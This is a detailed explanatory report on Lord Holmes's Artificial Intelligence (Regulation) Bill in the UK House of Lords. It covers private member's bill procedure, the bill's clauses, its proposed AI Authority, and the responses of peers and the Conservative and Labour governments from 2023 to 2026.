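# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and the UK government's own AI legislation

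## How a private member's bill works, and how this one reached Parliament twice

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a short piece of proposed UK legislation that would create a public body called the AI Authority and write principles for regulating artificial intelligence into law. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced it twice, but neither version became law. He first introduced it in November 2023. The Lords, the largely appointed upper chamber of the UK Parliament, passed it in May 2024, but a general election came before the elected House of Commons had considered it. Holmes introduced the same text again in March 2025, but that version was never debated.

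Lord Holmes's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that its sponsor is a member of one of the two Houses who is not acting for the government. This makes it much less likely to become law. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* explains that ministers control most of Parliament's time and introduce almost all legislation. Other members' bills compete for the remaining time.

### Lord Holmes as a legislator

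Holmes joined the Lords in September 2013 and has sat as a Conservative since, except for about fifteen months in 2019 and 2020 when he belonged to no party group. Much of his committee work, listed in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, has concerned technology. He served on the Lords' Artificial Intelligence Committee in 2017–18, then on a committee on democracy and digital technologies, and on the Science and Technology Committee until January 2024. He also helped examine two narrow technical bills, on electronic trade documents and digital assets.

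Parallel Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond*, a profile on a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists 248 votes by him in the current Parliament, none against the majority of his party. It also lists two bills he introduced in 2016 and 2020 to ban unpaid work experience lasting more than four weeks. Neither got past first reading, so he already knew that such bills usually fail.

Peers must declare relevant outside interests when they first speak at each stage of a bill. Holmes declared that he advised Boston Limited, a supplier of computer servers, when he introduced the first AI bill and again when he opened the debate on it in March 2024. When he introduced the second bill, he named Socially Recruited, which he has elsewhere called "an AI business". By November 2025 his declarations covered the technology services company Endava, the law firm Simmons & Simmons, and a technology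 advisory committee of the Crown Estate, which manages the monarch's public land holdings. In March 2026 he added Submer, which makes cooling systems for data centres. The bill would give an AI business new duties, but those duties might bring work to a law firm.

### The policy the bill answered

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation. It proposed no new regulator. Existing ones, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, were to apply five principles within their own fields:

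- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Regulators had no new legal duty to follow any of this. Holmes included the principles in his bill, where, as he put it in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election*, they would be "put on a statutory footing". SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) reports the same five-part list from the bill. Holmes and the government barely differed on the principles, but they disagreed on whether the principles needed the force of law and a central body to oversee them.

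Two events in November 2023 set the timing of Holmes's bill. Early that month Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Days later came the King's Speech, which lists the bills the government plans for the coming session (a parliamentary year or longer period). It contained no AI bill, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed out the omission, according to Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023). Holmes introduced his bill on 22 November. He later told Computing (*Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*) that he meant it to deliver the "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" use of AI that the Bletchley declaration had promised. That is his reading of the declaration, which was a political statement and did not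 require anyone to legislate.

### Point of use and point of development

Much of the later argument turns on where in an AI system's life the rules should apply.

Regulation at the point of use covers what an AI system is used for. The medicines regulator oversees a hospital's use of AI to predict how drugs interact, and the financial regulators oversee a bank's use of AI to decide on loans. The company that trained the underlying model may never deal with any of these regulators. Regulation at the point of development applies to that company, before or when it releases the model. A typical example would be a legal requirement to test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities before customers can use it.

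The white paper took the first approach, and the Labour government elected in 2024 has largely kept to it. In February 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Holmes, in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that existing regulators already covered most AI systems "at the point of use". In a Lords debate that June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, the minister argued more fully that sector regulators understand the risks and competition in their own markets, and that each has to weigh AI against its other duties, such as protecting consumers or, in energy, cutting carbon emissions. A single set of rules might be more consistent, but she did not think consistency should always come first.

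Holmes objected in that debate that some areas have no competent regulator, and that a citizen who encounters AI in health, tax, education and benefits has no reason to expect the same treatment in each. Other peers worried about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic had released only to selected partners because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Such a danger exists before any hospital or bank adopts the model, so a sector regulator would deal with it late, if at all.

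The two objections require different laws. Better coordination between regulators could close the gaps Holmes describes without regulating model developers, but solving the Mythos problem requires someone with authority over the developer. Holmes's bill mainly addresses the first objection. Its duties would apply to businesses that develop AI as well as those that use it, but it has no separate regime for the most capable models, which were the target of the legislation Labour promised in 2024.

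### How a private member's bill proceeds

A Lords private member's bill usually starts with a ballot, under rules set out in UK Parliament's *Public bills*, a chapter of the Lords' procedural guide. Two working days after the King's Speech, the House draws as many as 25 bills from those that peers have entered, one per peer. Their sponsors introduce them in the order drawn, two on each sitting day, starting a week later. A peer whose bill isn't drawn can still introduce one, but only after the ballot bills have been introduced.

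The bill then goes through five stages:

1. First reading is a formality. The sponsor reads out the bill's long title, nobody debates it, and the House orders the text to be published.
2. Second reading is a debate on the general principles, with a reply from a minister. It comes at least two weekends later.
3. Committee is where peers go through the clauses and propose amendments, normally after a gap of 14 days or more. If nobody has any amendments or wishes to speak, the House can cancel the stage by "discharging the order of commitment", that is, withdrawing its earlier decision to send the bill to a committee.
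4. Report allows further amendments. A bill whose committee stage the House has discharged skips it.
5. Third reading is the last chance to amend, after which the House passes the bill and sends it to the Commons.

The Lords has no hours reserved for private members' bills. Government bills normally take priority, and each sponsor has to negotiate a date for every stage with the Government Whips' Office, which manages the timetable. Once a bill has a date, it tends to progress, because peers, unlike MPs, generally don't try to block bills by talking until time runs out, as the Hansard Society notes in *Private Members' Bills* (2019).

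Getting a bill through the Commons is much harder. An MP has to adopt the bill, which then joins a queue for thirteen Fridays a session, around 65 hours in all. On the first seven, priority goes to bills from the 20 MPs who won the Commons' own ballot. An opponent can block a bill by talking until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and few MPs are at Westminster on a Friday. A bill that the House has not reached by the end of the day can still go through if no MP objects.

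Ministers can also block a bill that involves new public spending, because it needs a "money resolution", which only the government can move. Holmes's bill would almost certainly have needed one, since the AI Authority would have required staff and premises. Even with a Commons majority in favour, the bill would have depended on ministers' cooperation.

Few of these bills therefore become law. Of the more than 2,500 private members' bills introduced between 2010 and 2024, the Institute for Government counts 110 that became law, five of which began in the Lords. It also found that more than half of the bills that got a second reading and a committee date in their first House became law, but this is a poor guide to the prospects of a peer's bill that ministers did not want, even one that had cleared every Lords stage, as Holmes's had. Three-quarters of the successful bills came from winners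 of the Commons ballot, and government departments had drafted some of them. Holmes was being optimistic when he wrote in June 2024 that his bill had been "teed up for its passage through the Commons".

Peers introduce such bills anyway, often to argue for a change in the law and press the government to make it. Any bill that has not received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, falls when the session ends. The two Houses can agree to carry a government bill over into the next session, but they have no such arrangement for private members' bills, so the sponsor has to start again from first reading.

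### The first bill, 2023–24

Lord Holmes's bill came out near the top of the 2023 ballot, according to his *Private Members' Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. It still took four months to get a second reading, but then finished its remaining Lords stages in seven weeks.

| Stage | First bill (HL Bill 11) | Second bill (HL Bill 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Lords ballot | Near the top | None |
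| First reading | 22 November 2023 | 4 March 2025 |
| Second reading | 22 March 2024 | Not reached |
| Committee | Discharged, 24 April 2024 | Not reached |
| Third reading | Passed unamended, 10 May 2024 | Not reached |
| Commons stages | None | None |
| Fell at end of session | 24 May 2024 | 29 April 2026 |

The Lords passed the bill quickly, but without ever debating its wording clause by clause. On 24 April Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records, and the House discharged the committee stage. The bill's passage without amendment is good evidence that no peer wanted to block it, but much weaker evidence that the House thought the text was ready to become law.

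Sunak had called a general election, and the session ended two weeks after the bill's third reading. UK Parliament's *4th prorogation of the 58th Parliament* dates the prorogation, or formal closing of the session, to 24 May 2024. Under the Lords' rules the bill fell that day, although Holmes has said that it fell when Parliament was dissolved, which happened on 30 May.

### The second bill, 2024–26

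Holmes planned to reintroduce the bill as soon as the new session began. The King's Speech was due on 17 July 2024, and he hoped to place in the top 25 of the ballot again. The draw took place two days later, and UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024) does not list his bill among the results. A narrower bill by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, on automated decision-making by public authorities, came seventeenth.

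Holmes introduced his bill on 4 March 2025, almost six months after the last ballot bill's introduction slot on 13 September 2024. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *AI Regulations for the UK* that the text was the same as in 2023. The official record of the bill's papers, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, contains only the bill as introduced.

The bill went nearly fourteen months without a second reading in an unusually long session, so shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. Missing the ballot put it behind 25 others, and any date needed the whips' agreement, but it is not clear whether Holmes asked for a date and failed to get one. He had certainly not lost interest, since on 3 February 2026 he was circulating a *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), in which he called again for a cross-cutting AI law and directed readers to the 2023 text.

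The session ended on 29 April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *1st prorogation of the 59th Parliament*, and the second bill fell with it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* describes the bill as "currently before Parliament", which has been out of date since that day.

A new session opened on 13 May 2026, and there is no sign of a third bill. In mid-November the alphabetical list in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Bills* had no Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, though Holmes could have used a different title. The list included an Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill and an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, but both began in the Commons, so neither can be his. He is known to have used other routes in the new session. He secured the June debate on whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill, and he has proposed AI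 amendments to government bills on social housing and financial services, which Westminster Brief's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* lists among his speeches up to July.

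## What the bill would require, clause by clause

Holmes's bill has nine clauses on five pages. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, as printed in November 2023, would place most duties either on an AI Authority that does not yet exist or on the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister in charge. The minister would have to supply the detail through regulations, which are laws that ministers make under powers in an Act and which get less scrutiny than a bill.

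The only sign of a change in the 2025 version is the year in the Act's title, which was 2024 in the first print and is 2025 in Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 (HL Bill 76) including design requirements* (2025).

### What the Act would do by itself

| Clause | What the Act itself would do | What would wait for ministers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Authority | Oblige the Secretary of State to create it, with 11 functions | Its creation |
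| 2. Principles | Set 14 principles for the Authority to consider | Any effect, until the Authority exists |
| 3. Sandboxes | Oblige the Authority to build them with regulators | Any effect, until the Authority exists |
| 4. AI officers | Add AI to some companies' annual reports | The officers and their duties |
| 5. Training data, labelling, audit | Oblige the Secretary of State to make rules on these subjects | Every duty on developers, suppliers and users |
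| 6. Public engagement | Oblige the Authority to engage and consult the public | Any effect, until the Authority exists |
| 7. Definition | Define AI | Nothing |
| 8. Regulations | Allow regulations to create offences and fines | Which offences, and how large the fines |
| 9. Extent and start | Apply the Act across the UK from the day it passes | Nothing |

The Act would come into force on the day it passed, but the bill sets no deadline for making any of the regulations. Ministers would have to consult the AI Authority before making rules under clauses 4 and 5, so a government slow to create the Authority would delay nearly everything else.

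Only one duty on business would start at once. Clause 4(2) would amend the Companies Act 2006 so that a company's strategic report, the part of its annual report that already deals with environmental and social matters, also covered its development, deployment or use of AI. Data Protection Report reads this duty as applying only to listed companies. The duty would be incomplete at first, because the strategic report would have to name the company's AI officer, a post that would not exist until ministers made the regulations. Clause 7 defines AI only for the purposes of Holmes's own Act, so the term would be undefined in the Companies Act.

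### The AI Authority

Under clause 1, the Authority would have to:

- ensure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI, and that their approaches align
- look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities
- coordinate a review of existing law, including product safety, privacy and consumer protection
- evaluate how well the regulatory framework and the principles work, including whether they support innovation
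- monitor risks from AI across the economy and look ahead for new trends, consulting the industry
- support testbeds and sandboxes
- accredit independent AI auditors
- educate businesses and the public
- promote compatibility with other countries' rules

At second reading, Holmes told peers that he did not want a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024). He said the scope of his proposed regulator would be little bigger than that of a unit already planned inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy.

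The list fits that description except for the word "ensure". The Authority would have to ensure that other regulators take account of AI and act consistently, but the bill gives it no express power to instruct them or to demand information from them. If the medicines regulator and the data protection regulator disagreed about a hospital's AI system, the Authority could try to persuade them. Ministers would also have no duty to respond when the Authority found a gap.

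The bill does not define "relevant regulators" either. In his closing speech, Holmes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, admitted that he was "probably" letting the word "relevant" do "some quite heavy lifting". He had in mind all the economic regulators and any regulator in a sector where people develop, deploy or use AI, which by now could be nearly all of them. He also asked the minister for a full list of the UK's regulators, a sensible place to start looking for gaps between them.

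### The principles bind only the Authority

Clause 2 contains 14 principles in four groups. The first five are the white paper principles. The next three are that businesses should be open about their use of AI, test it thoroughly and transparently, and obey existing law. Another five are that AI systems should comply with equalities legislation, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination, meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find and reuse. The last is that any burden should be proportionate to the benefits, considering the risk, the cost and whether the burden "enhances UK international competitiveness".

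The Authority "must have regard to" these principles, so it has to consider them but can still decide against them. Clause 2 puts no duty on anyone else, including existing regulators and businesses, although Clyde & Co's *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025) says businesses would have to adhere to the five white paper principles. According to Data Protection Report, the Conservative government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to its principles after a trial period. The bill is weaker on this point than the policy Holmes wanted to strengthen, because the principles would affect the regulators of hospitals and banks only through the Authority.

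### Sandboxes and public engagement

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Clause 3 would require the Authority to work with the relevant regulators to build sandboxes for AI. Tests would have to be small in scale and have a clear objective, and firms would get help choosing safeguards for consumers.

Holmes modelled the clause on the UK's 2016 financial technology sandbox, which he said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied. The clause keeps terms from financial regulation, such as "authorised firms" and "regulated activities". These terms suit a sector where firms need a licence to operate, but they are hard to apply to recruitment, where employers need no licence to choose staff. The clause does not suspend any existing law for the firms taking part.

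Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a programme of "meaningful, long-term public engagement" on AI's opportunities and risks, and to consult on how best to do so. It would not require anyone to act on the public's views. Holmes called this "probably the most important clause in the Bill" because he doubted that people would trust AI without a say in it. He pointed to Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies as a model.

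### An AI officer in every business

Clause 4 would oblige ministers to require "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to have a designated AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination, and that the data was unbiased, though this last duty would apply only "so far as reasonably practicable". The wider duty has no such qualification, so on a plain reading the officer would have to guarantee that the business's use of AI was ethical.

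The duty to have an AI officer has no threshold for size or risk. A café owner who drafts menus with a chatbot would need one, just as a bank would. Holmes addressed this concern at second reading, saying the officer was "to be conceived of not as a person but as a role" and would not need to be "a whole person in a start-up". The duty would also be subject to proportionality.

His point about the role is fair, since nothing in the clause would stop the café owner from taking it on. Proportionality offers less protection, because it binds the Authority, while the Secretary of State would write the rules on AI officers and need only consult the Authority. Ministers could lighten the officer's duties under clause 4(3), but the clause gives them no clear power to exempt small firms from having an officer. Clause 5 expressly allows "different provision for different cases", and a similar line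 in clause 4 would have dealt with most of the problem.

### Training data, labelling and audit

Clause 5 covers the most ground. It would oblige ministers to make regulations with these effects:

- Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all third-party data and intellectual property used in the training.
- They would also have to assure the Authority that they had informed consent for all of it and had complied with copyright and other intellectual property obligations.
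- Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would have to give customers clear health warnings and labels, and a chance to give or withhold consent in advance.
- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let independent auditors, accredited by the Authority, examine its processes and systems.

The printed text wrongly lists the labelling and audit duties as sub-items under the words "any person involved in training AI must", when they should stand alone. Read literally, a person who trains AI "must any person supplying a product or service involving AI must give customers" warnings. There is also a paragraph (a) with no paragraph (b). The intended meaning is clear enough, and a simple amendment would have fixed the text, but the Lords skipped the committee stage. Holmes reprinted the faulty version in February 2025. Summaries have also misstated the clause. For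 example, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) attaches the audit duty to suppliers, when it would fall on every business that uses AI.

"Any person" involved in training AI would include even a student who trains a small model for coursework. Clause 5 does not specify how often audits would happen, who would pay for them or what would follow a bad result. Data Protection Report thought that parts of the clause, such as asking users to consent to the use of AI, made no commercial sense and would probably change in debate.

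Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. It expressly includes generative AI. Data Protection Report thought the definition might extend to sophisticated software that automates routine office processes. Holmes told peers that he had drawn it "deliberately broadly" and that they should debate it. A broad definition would do little harm if the bill only created a coordinating body, but it also determines who would need an officer and an audit.

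### What ministers could change or undo

Three weeks after Holmes introduced the bill, it was reported on by the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much law-making power each bill gives ministers. The committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) called it a "framework bill" that left much of the detail to regulations. It noted that ministers could use regulations to rewrite the Authority's 11 functions, the 14 principles and the definition of a sandbox, and could also dissolve the Authority. The committee drew the House's attention to these "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill" but did not recommend any particular amendment.

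Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve any regulations that created, changed or dissolved the Authority, altered the principles, or imposed offences, fees or fines. Other regulations would stand unless either House voted to annul them. Ministers would therefore not need a vote to require every business that uses AI to have an AI officer, but they would need both Houses' approval to introduce penalties for businesses that did not. The bill does not specify any offences or a maximum fine.

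Holmes also told peers that regulations would have to "go through" the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Clause 8 only requires ministers to lay the regulations before those bodies, which means formally presenting the text, and gives the bodies no vote.

The committee judged private members' bills by the same standard as government ones, but acknowledged that their sponsors have no departmental officials or professional government drafters to help them. This lack of help probably explains the muddle in clause 5. The wide powers seem more deliberate, since Holmes wanted law that could adapt as the technology changed. They would also let an unwilling government go years without creating the Authority, or create it and later dissolve it with Parliament's approval.

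### Holmes's eight cases

A month before he reintroduced the bill, Holmes (2025) described eight people whom AI already affects in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*: a voter, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a teenager attached to a chatbot, a photographer, a liver transplant patient and a headteacher. He presented them as types based on real situations and matched each to clauses in the bill.

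Clauses 2 and 6 each appear in five of the eight matches. For the voter, the benefit claimant, the teenager and the transplant patient, Holmes cites no clauses other than 1, 2 and 6. Those clauses put duties on the Authority or on ministers, but none on the organisation whose AI caused the problem.

The benefit claimant has lost universal credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, possibly because of a faulty algorithm, and cannot find out why or appeal. Holmes relies only on clause 2 to address this case. The bill's duties on officers and audits would not help, because they apply to "any business", and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefit, is not a business. Holmes's report also refers readers to Lord Clement-Jones's separate bill on automated decisions by public authorities, which fits the case much better.

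The photographer's case is a closer match, because AI developers have used the pictures without permission or payment, and clause 5 would require both a record of training data and informed consent. But the record would go to the Authority, with no duty to publish it, so the photographer might never learn whether the pictures were in it. The clause does not require payment, although Holmes told peers that creators wanted a "paid-for" arrangement and that the bill would end unpaid use.

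The bill's treatment of consent is a larger problem. In the same report, Holmes describes creators' objections to the government's plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opts out. The creators argued that opting out would be very time-consuming and perhaps technically impossible. Yet clause 5(2) would let ministers treat consent as "implied (opt-out)", so a minister could satisfy the bill with much the same arrangement that the photographer objects to.

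### A rejected job applicant

Holmes also used the job seeker's case in the Lords, asking where people could go if they were "on the wrong end" of an AI system's shortlisting decision. Suppose that ministers have made all the regulations the bill requires, and that an employer's screening tool, bought from a software company, rejects a qualified graduate before any person reads the application.

Because the employer uses AI, it would need an officer responsible for making that use unbiased and non-discriminatory, and it would have to admit accredited auditors. The software company would have the same duties. If it trained the tool, it would also have to give the Authority a record of the training data and an assurance that the data was used with consent. Holmes's report describes a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped in 2018 because it marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities,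 having learned from years of mostly male hiring. An officer checking the data, or an auditor testing the results, might catch such a fault.

The applicant might still never know that AI was involved. Holmes told peers that there would be clear labels for "anybody" subject to a service with AI in it, but clause 5 requires suppliers to inform "customers". The software company's customer is the employer, and the applicant has bought nothing from either of them, so the duties to label and to seek consent would probably not cover the applicant. They might apply to a commercial job site that screened its own users.

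The applicant would not gain a right of redress either. In the bill, "contestability and redress" is only one of the principles the Authority must consider. No clause entitles the applicant to an explanation, a human review, compensation or a hearing from the Authority. Regulations could make the employer liable to a fine, but a fine would not reopen the application. The applicant would still depend on existing law, chiefly a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, which requires some evidence of how the tool treated people.

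The bill would help to document the gap in redress but would not close it, though it might lead to a remedy later. The Authority could report that recruitment had no competent regulator, and ministers could use clause 1(3) to add complaints to the Authority's functions. In February 2026, Holmes still listed "limited, unclear" and sometimes "non-existent" routes to redress among the gaps in the government's approach in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026).

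### A company training a frontier model

A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party material used in training. For a model trained on much of the public web, that record would be enormous. The company would also have to provide assurance that the material was used with consent, appoint an AI officer, give customers warnings and labels, and allow audits of its processes and systems. The bill does not make clear whether the training-data duties would apply to a company that trained its model abroad and sold access in the UK.

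The bill has no threshold based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, so almost all of these duties would apply equally to a small firm training a model to sort invoices. The EU treats the most advanced models separately. Simmons & Simmons describe a draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act with a section only for developers of those models, covering model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

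Holmes's bill would not require the company to submit the model to the government for testing before release. The principle that businesses should test AI "thoroughly and transparently" would not bind the company, and an audit would not have to happen before release or produce a pass or fail. The officer's duty covers safe "use of AI by the business", which may not include what customers do with the model. If an auditor found that the model could help someone make a weapon, no clause would expressly empower the Authority or a minister to stop the release.

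Ministers could use regulations to require stricter audits for frontier developers, since clause 5 allows different rules for different cases, and to add model testing to the Authority's functions. A ban on releasing untested models would be much harder to fit within the powers in clauses 4 and 5, and would probably need another Act.

Holmes told peers that the Bletchley summit had "understandably" focused on safety, and that the task now was to deal with the ways AI was already affecting people's lives.

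## How the Lords and two governments answered the bill

Neither government supported Holmes's bill, but they gave different reasons. In 2024 Conservative ministers thought it was too early for a law and expected to need one later. Labour welcomed the bill's principles in opposition, then argued in office that existing regulators should handle most AI.

### Support and doubts at second reading

The second reading debate in March 2024, which Parallel Parliament reproduces from Hansard, the official record, lasted almost two and a half hours. Eighteen peers spoke between Holmes's opening and the minister's reply. Three, all Conservatives, argued against the AI Authority, and the rest welcomed the bill or at least its aims. But peers who attend a Friday debate on a private member's bill usually care about its subject, so these speakers may not have been typical of the House.

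Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, called the bill "well-judged and balanced". He thought Sunak's position incoherent because the prime minister described AI as an existential threat while insisting that it needed no new regulator. The Conservative Lord Young of Cookham had looked in the white paper for a list of the UK's regulators and what they regulate, and found none. In education alone, he named the department, the schools inspectorate, the exams regulator and the universities regulator, and asked which of them was looking at the use of AI to mark homework. He wanted the bill's search for regulatory gaps kept even if the full bill did not pass.

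Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued that 19th-century courts had sometimes gone wrong by making separate rules for separate markets. He wanted one simple set of standards but suggested independent self-regulation, warning that people would "recoil in horror" from another large statutory regulator. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, backed the bill because he wanted a single, dedicated and "very well-funded" regulator. Both men could support the bill because it left the Authority's size and future powers open.

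Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Holmes that she could not support his bill because she disagreed with "the concept of an AI authority". She wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models and existing regulators with the means to hold technology firms to account. Her committee had just reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. She feared that extensive rules would entrench the companies that already dominate the market, but she did want the government to update copyright law.

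Lord Vaizey of Didcot found the number of existing AI bodies confusing already and preferred to rely on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators that work together on digital matters. Lord Ranger of Northwood doubted that one authority could oversee other regulators, monitor the whole economy and encourage innovation without vast resources, and he opposed putting health warnings on AI products. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but worried that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim.

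Some of the resistance to a new regulator applies more to Holmes's speech than to his bill. In the speech he called the Authority "an agile, right-sized regulator" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024), but clause 1 would create only a coordinating body.

### Viscount Camrose's reservations

Viscount Camrose, replying for DSIT, said that existing regulators could start applying the white paper principles without waiting for a new system, and that the government was spending £10 million to improve their AI skills. He then went through the bill's main proposals.

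He wanted a non-statutory central function inside DSIT instead of an AI Authority. It would monitor risks and coordinate regulators while the government reviewed their powers. He accepted that ministers might later have reason to move it out of central government.

He conceded more on the principles. Once regulators had spent some time applying them voluntarily, the government expected to put those regulators under a legal duty to take the principles into account. The duty would have gone further than clause 2 of Holmes's bill.

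Camrose thought it was too soon to require AI officers, even for developers of the most capable systems, and that the requirement could become a burden out of proportion to the risk in most uses of AI. The criticism is fair, because the clause would apply even to a café owner with a chatbot.

He also opposed a labelling law because nobody had yet proved that any labelling and identification technology worked at scale. That is a good argument against requiring hidden marks in AI-generated pictures or text, but a weaker one against clause 5, since a bank could probably comply by telling customers that it uses AI to help decide on their loans.

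His most general objection was that early laws might be ineffective or disproportionate, or "quickly become out of date". Holmes had already asked what ministers would know in 12 months that they did not know then. The wide rewriting powers in his bill, which the Delegated Powers Committee had pointed out, also offered some protection against the law becoming out of date.

Seven weeks later, at third reading, Camrose reported that regulators had published their AI plans, DSIT had set up a team to monitor risks, and a joint advisory service for innovators had opened, although the steering committee he had promised in March was still being designed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading*, he told peers that the government did not support the bill but was "not ruling out new law in the future". Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Britain had lost the momentum of the Bletchley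 summit, which Camrose did not accept. Holmes warned that without a UK law, businesses looking for certainty would follow the EU's AI Act instead.

### What Labour said in opposition

Baroness Twycross spoke for Labour at second reading. She called it unfortunate that the white paper proposed no new AI regulator, and referred to the period "until such time as an independent AI regulator is established". She said self-regulation was "simply not enough" and that a Labour government would "act decisively and not delay", and would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI. She was more careful about Holmes's bill, saying that Labour welcomed its principles but remained "open-minded" about the solution.

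At third reading, Leong said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and set up a regulatory innovation office, and he wished the bill well in the Commons. He warned that the most powerful models could undermine elections or help terrorists build weapons if left unchecked.

Holmes had reason to take this as support, and he thanked the Labour front bench for backing "all the principles". But neither Labour speaker promised to create the AI Authority, and Leong said the purpose, form and extent of regulation needed further debate. Labour launched the Regulatory Innovation Office in 2024 but did not introduce the binding regulation.

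### Labour ministers and the second bill

The second bill was never debated, so no minister had to answer it clause by clause. In The Independent's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’*, a government spokesperson said the government "remains committed to bringing forward legislation" and would consult the public "in due course". LBC (2025) published the same story on 10 March, six days after the bill's first reading. The statement did not address the Authority or any other part of the bill.

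Holmes complained that "all has gone quiet" since Labour's promises. He told Computing that the government seemed to be siding with "the US and Big Tech".

Holmes got a fuller answer in the Lords on 29 April 2025, when he asked whether the government planned cross-sector AI legislation that year. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, described three strands of policy (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Existing regulators would cover their own fields and cooperate more through a forum that now had extra money. A market in assurance tools would help show that AI systems had passed proper checks. The government would also consult on the newest models, including any that reached general or superhuman intelligence.

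Only the third strand was likely to lead to an AI bill. Camrose, now in opposition, asked about the legislation's scope, timing and purpose. Vallance answered only on scope, saying the government's bill would not cover anything existing regulators could do. This ruled out most of what Holmes wanted from a cross-sector law, although Labour had wished his bill well eleven months earlier.

### The debate of 4 June 2026

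Holmes's debate in June 2026 was about whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill. It was a Question for Short Debate, in which peers discuss a question to the government and a minister replies. It lasted an hour and took place in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and does not vote. The debate was not a stage of either of his bills, the second of which had fallen five weeks earlier.

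Holmes had eight minutes to speak but said he could answer in one word, "yes". He again called for AI officers, labelling, public engagement and principles in statute, but no one discussed the text of the fallen bill. Most backbenchers had about two minutes each. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that many of them wanted the government to do more but disagreed about what it should do.

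| Peer | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| Lord Harper (Conservative) | A short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles |
| Lord Thomas (crossbench) | One set of principles, preferably with a single regulator |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | A law making the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body |
| Baroness Harding (Conservative) | A commission like the one on human embryology in the 1980s, then a green paper and a white paper |
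| Lord McNally (Liberal Democrat) | A cross-party committee of both Houses to examine proposals for a bill |
| Lord Watson (Labour) | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models |
| Lord Young of Acton (Conservative) | An international framework, starting with the United States |

More peers than in 2024 wanted rules for the companies that build AI models, which Holmes's bill did little to provide. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden asked whether ministers would consider regulating AI during development and require testing before release. The Bishop of Hereford also wanted safeguards during development, because he thought the worst risks were not confined to any one sector.

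Lord Harper, who had served in the previous government, wanted something close to the duty Camrose had expected to introduce. He did not want a single AI regulator, and said each regulator should balance the principles against its existing duties on growth and innovation. He also wanted Parliament to act quickly, rather than take the seven years he said it had taken over the Online Safety Act. His proposal would need no new body, but it would not by itself help in a field that has no regulator.

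Lord Young of Acton thought more red tape would favour companies that could afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". Stowell had raised a similar concern in 2024. Neither estimated the cost, but the concern is reasonable for the bill's officer and audit duties. A body that only coordinated regulators would cost small firms much less.

Young also argued that Anthropic's decision to have the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos Preview showed that companies have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. Watson drew the opposite lesson, saying that Anthropic had held the model back from the public but a company more intent on profit might not. Watson's argument is stronger, because one company's good conduct is weak evidence of how another will behave.

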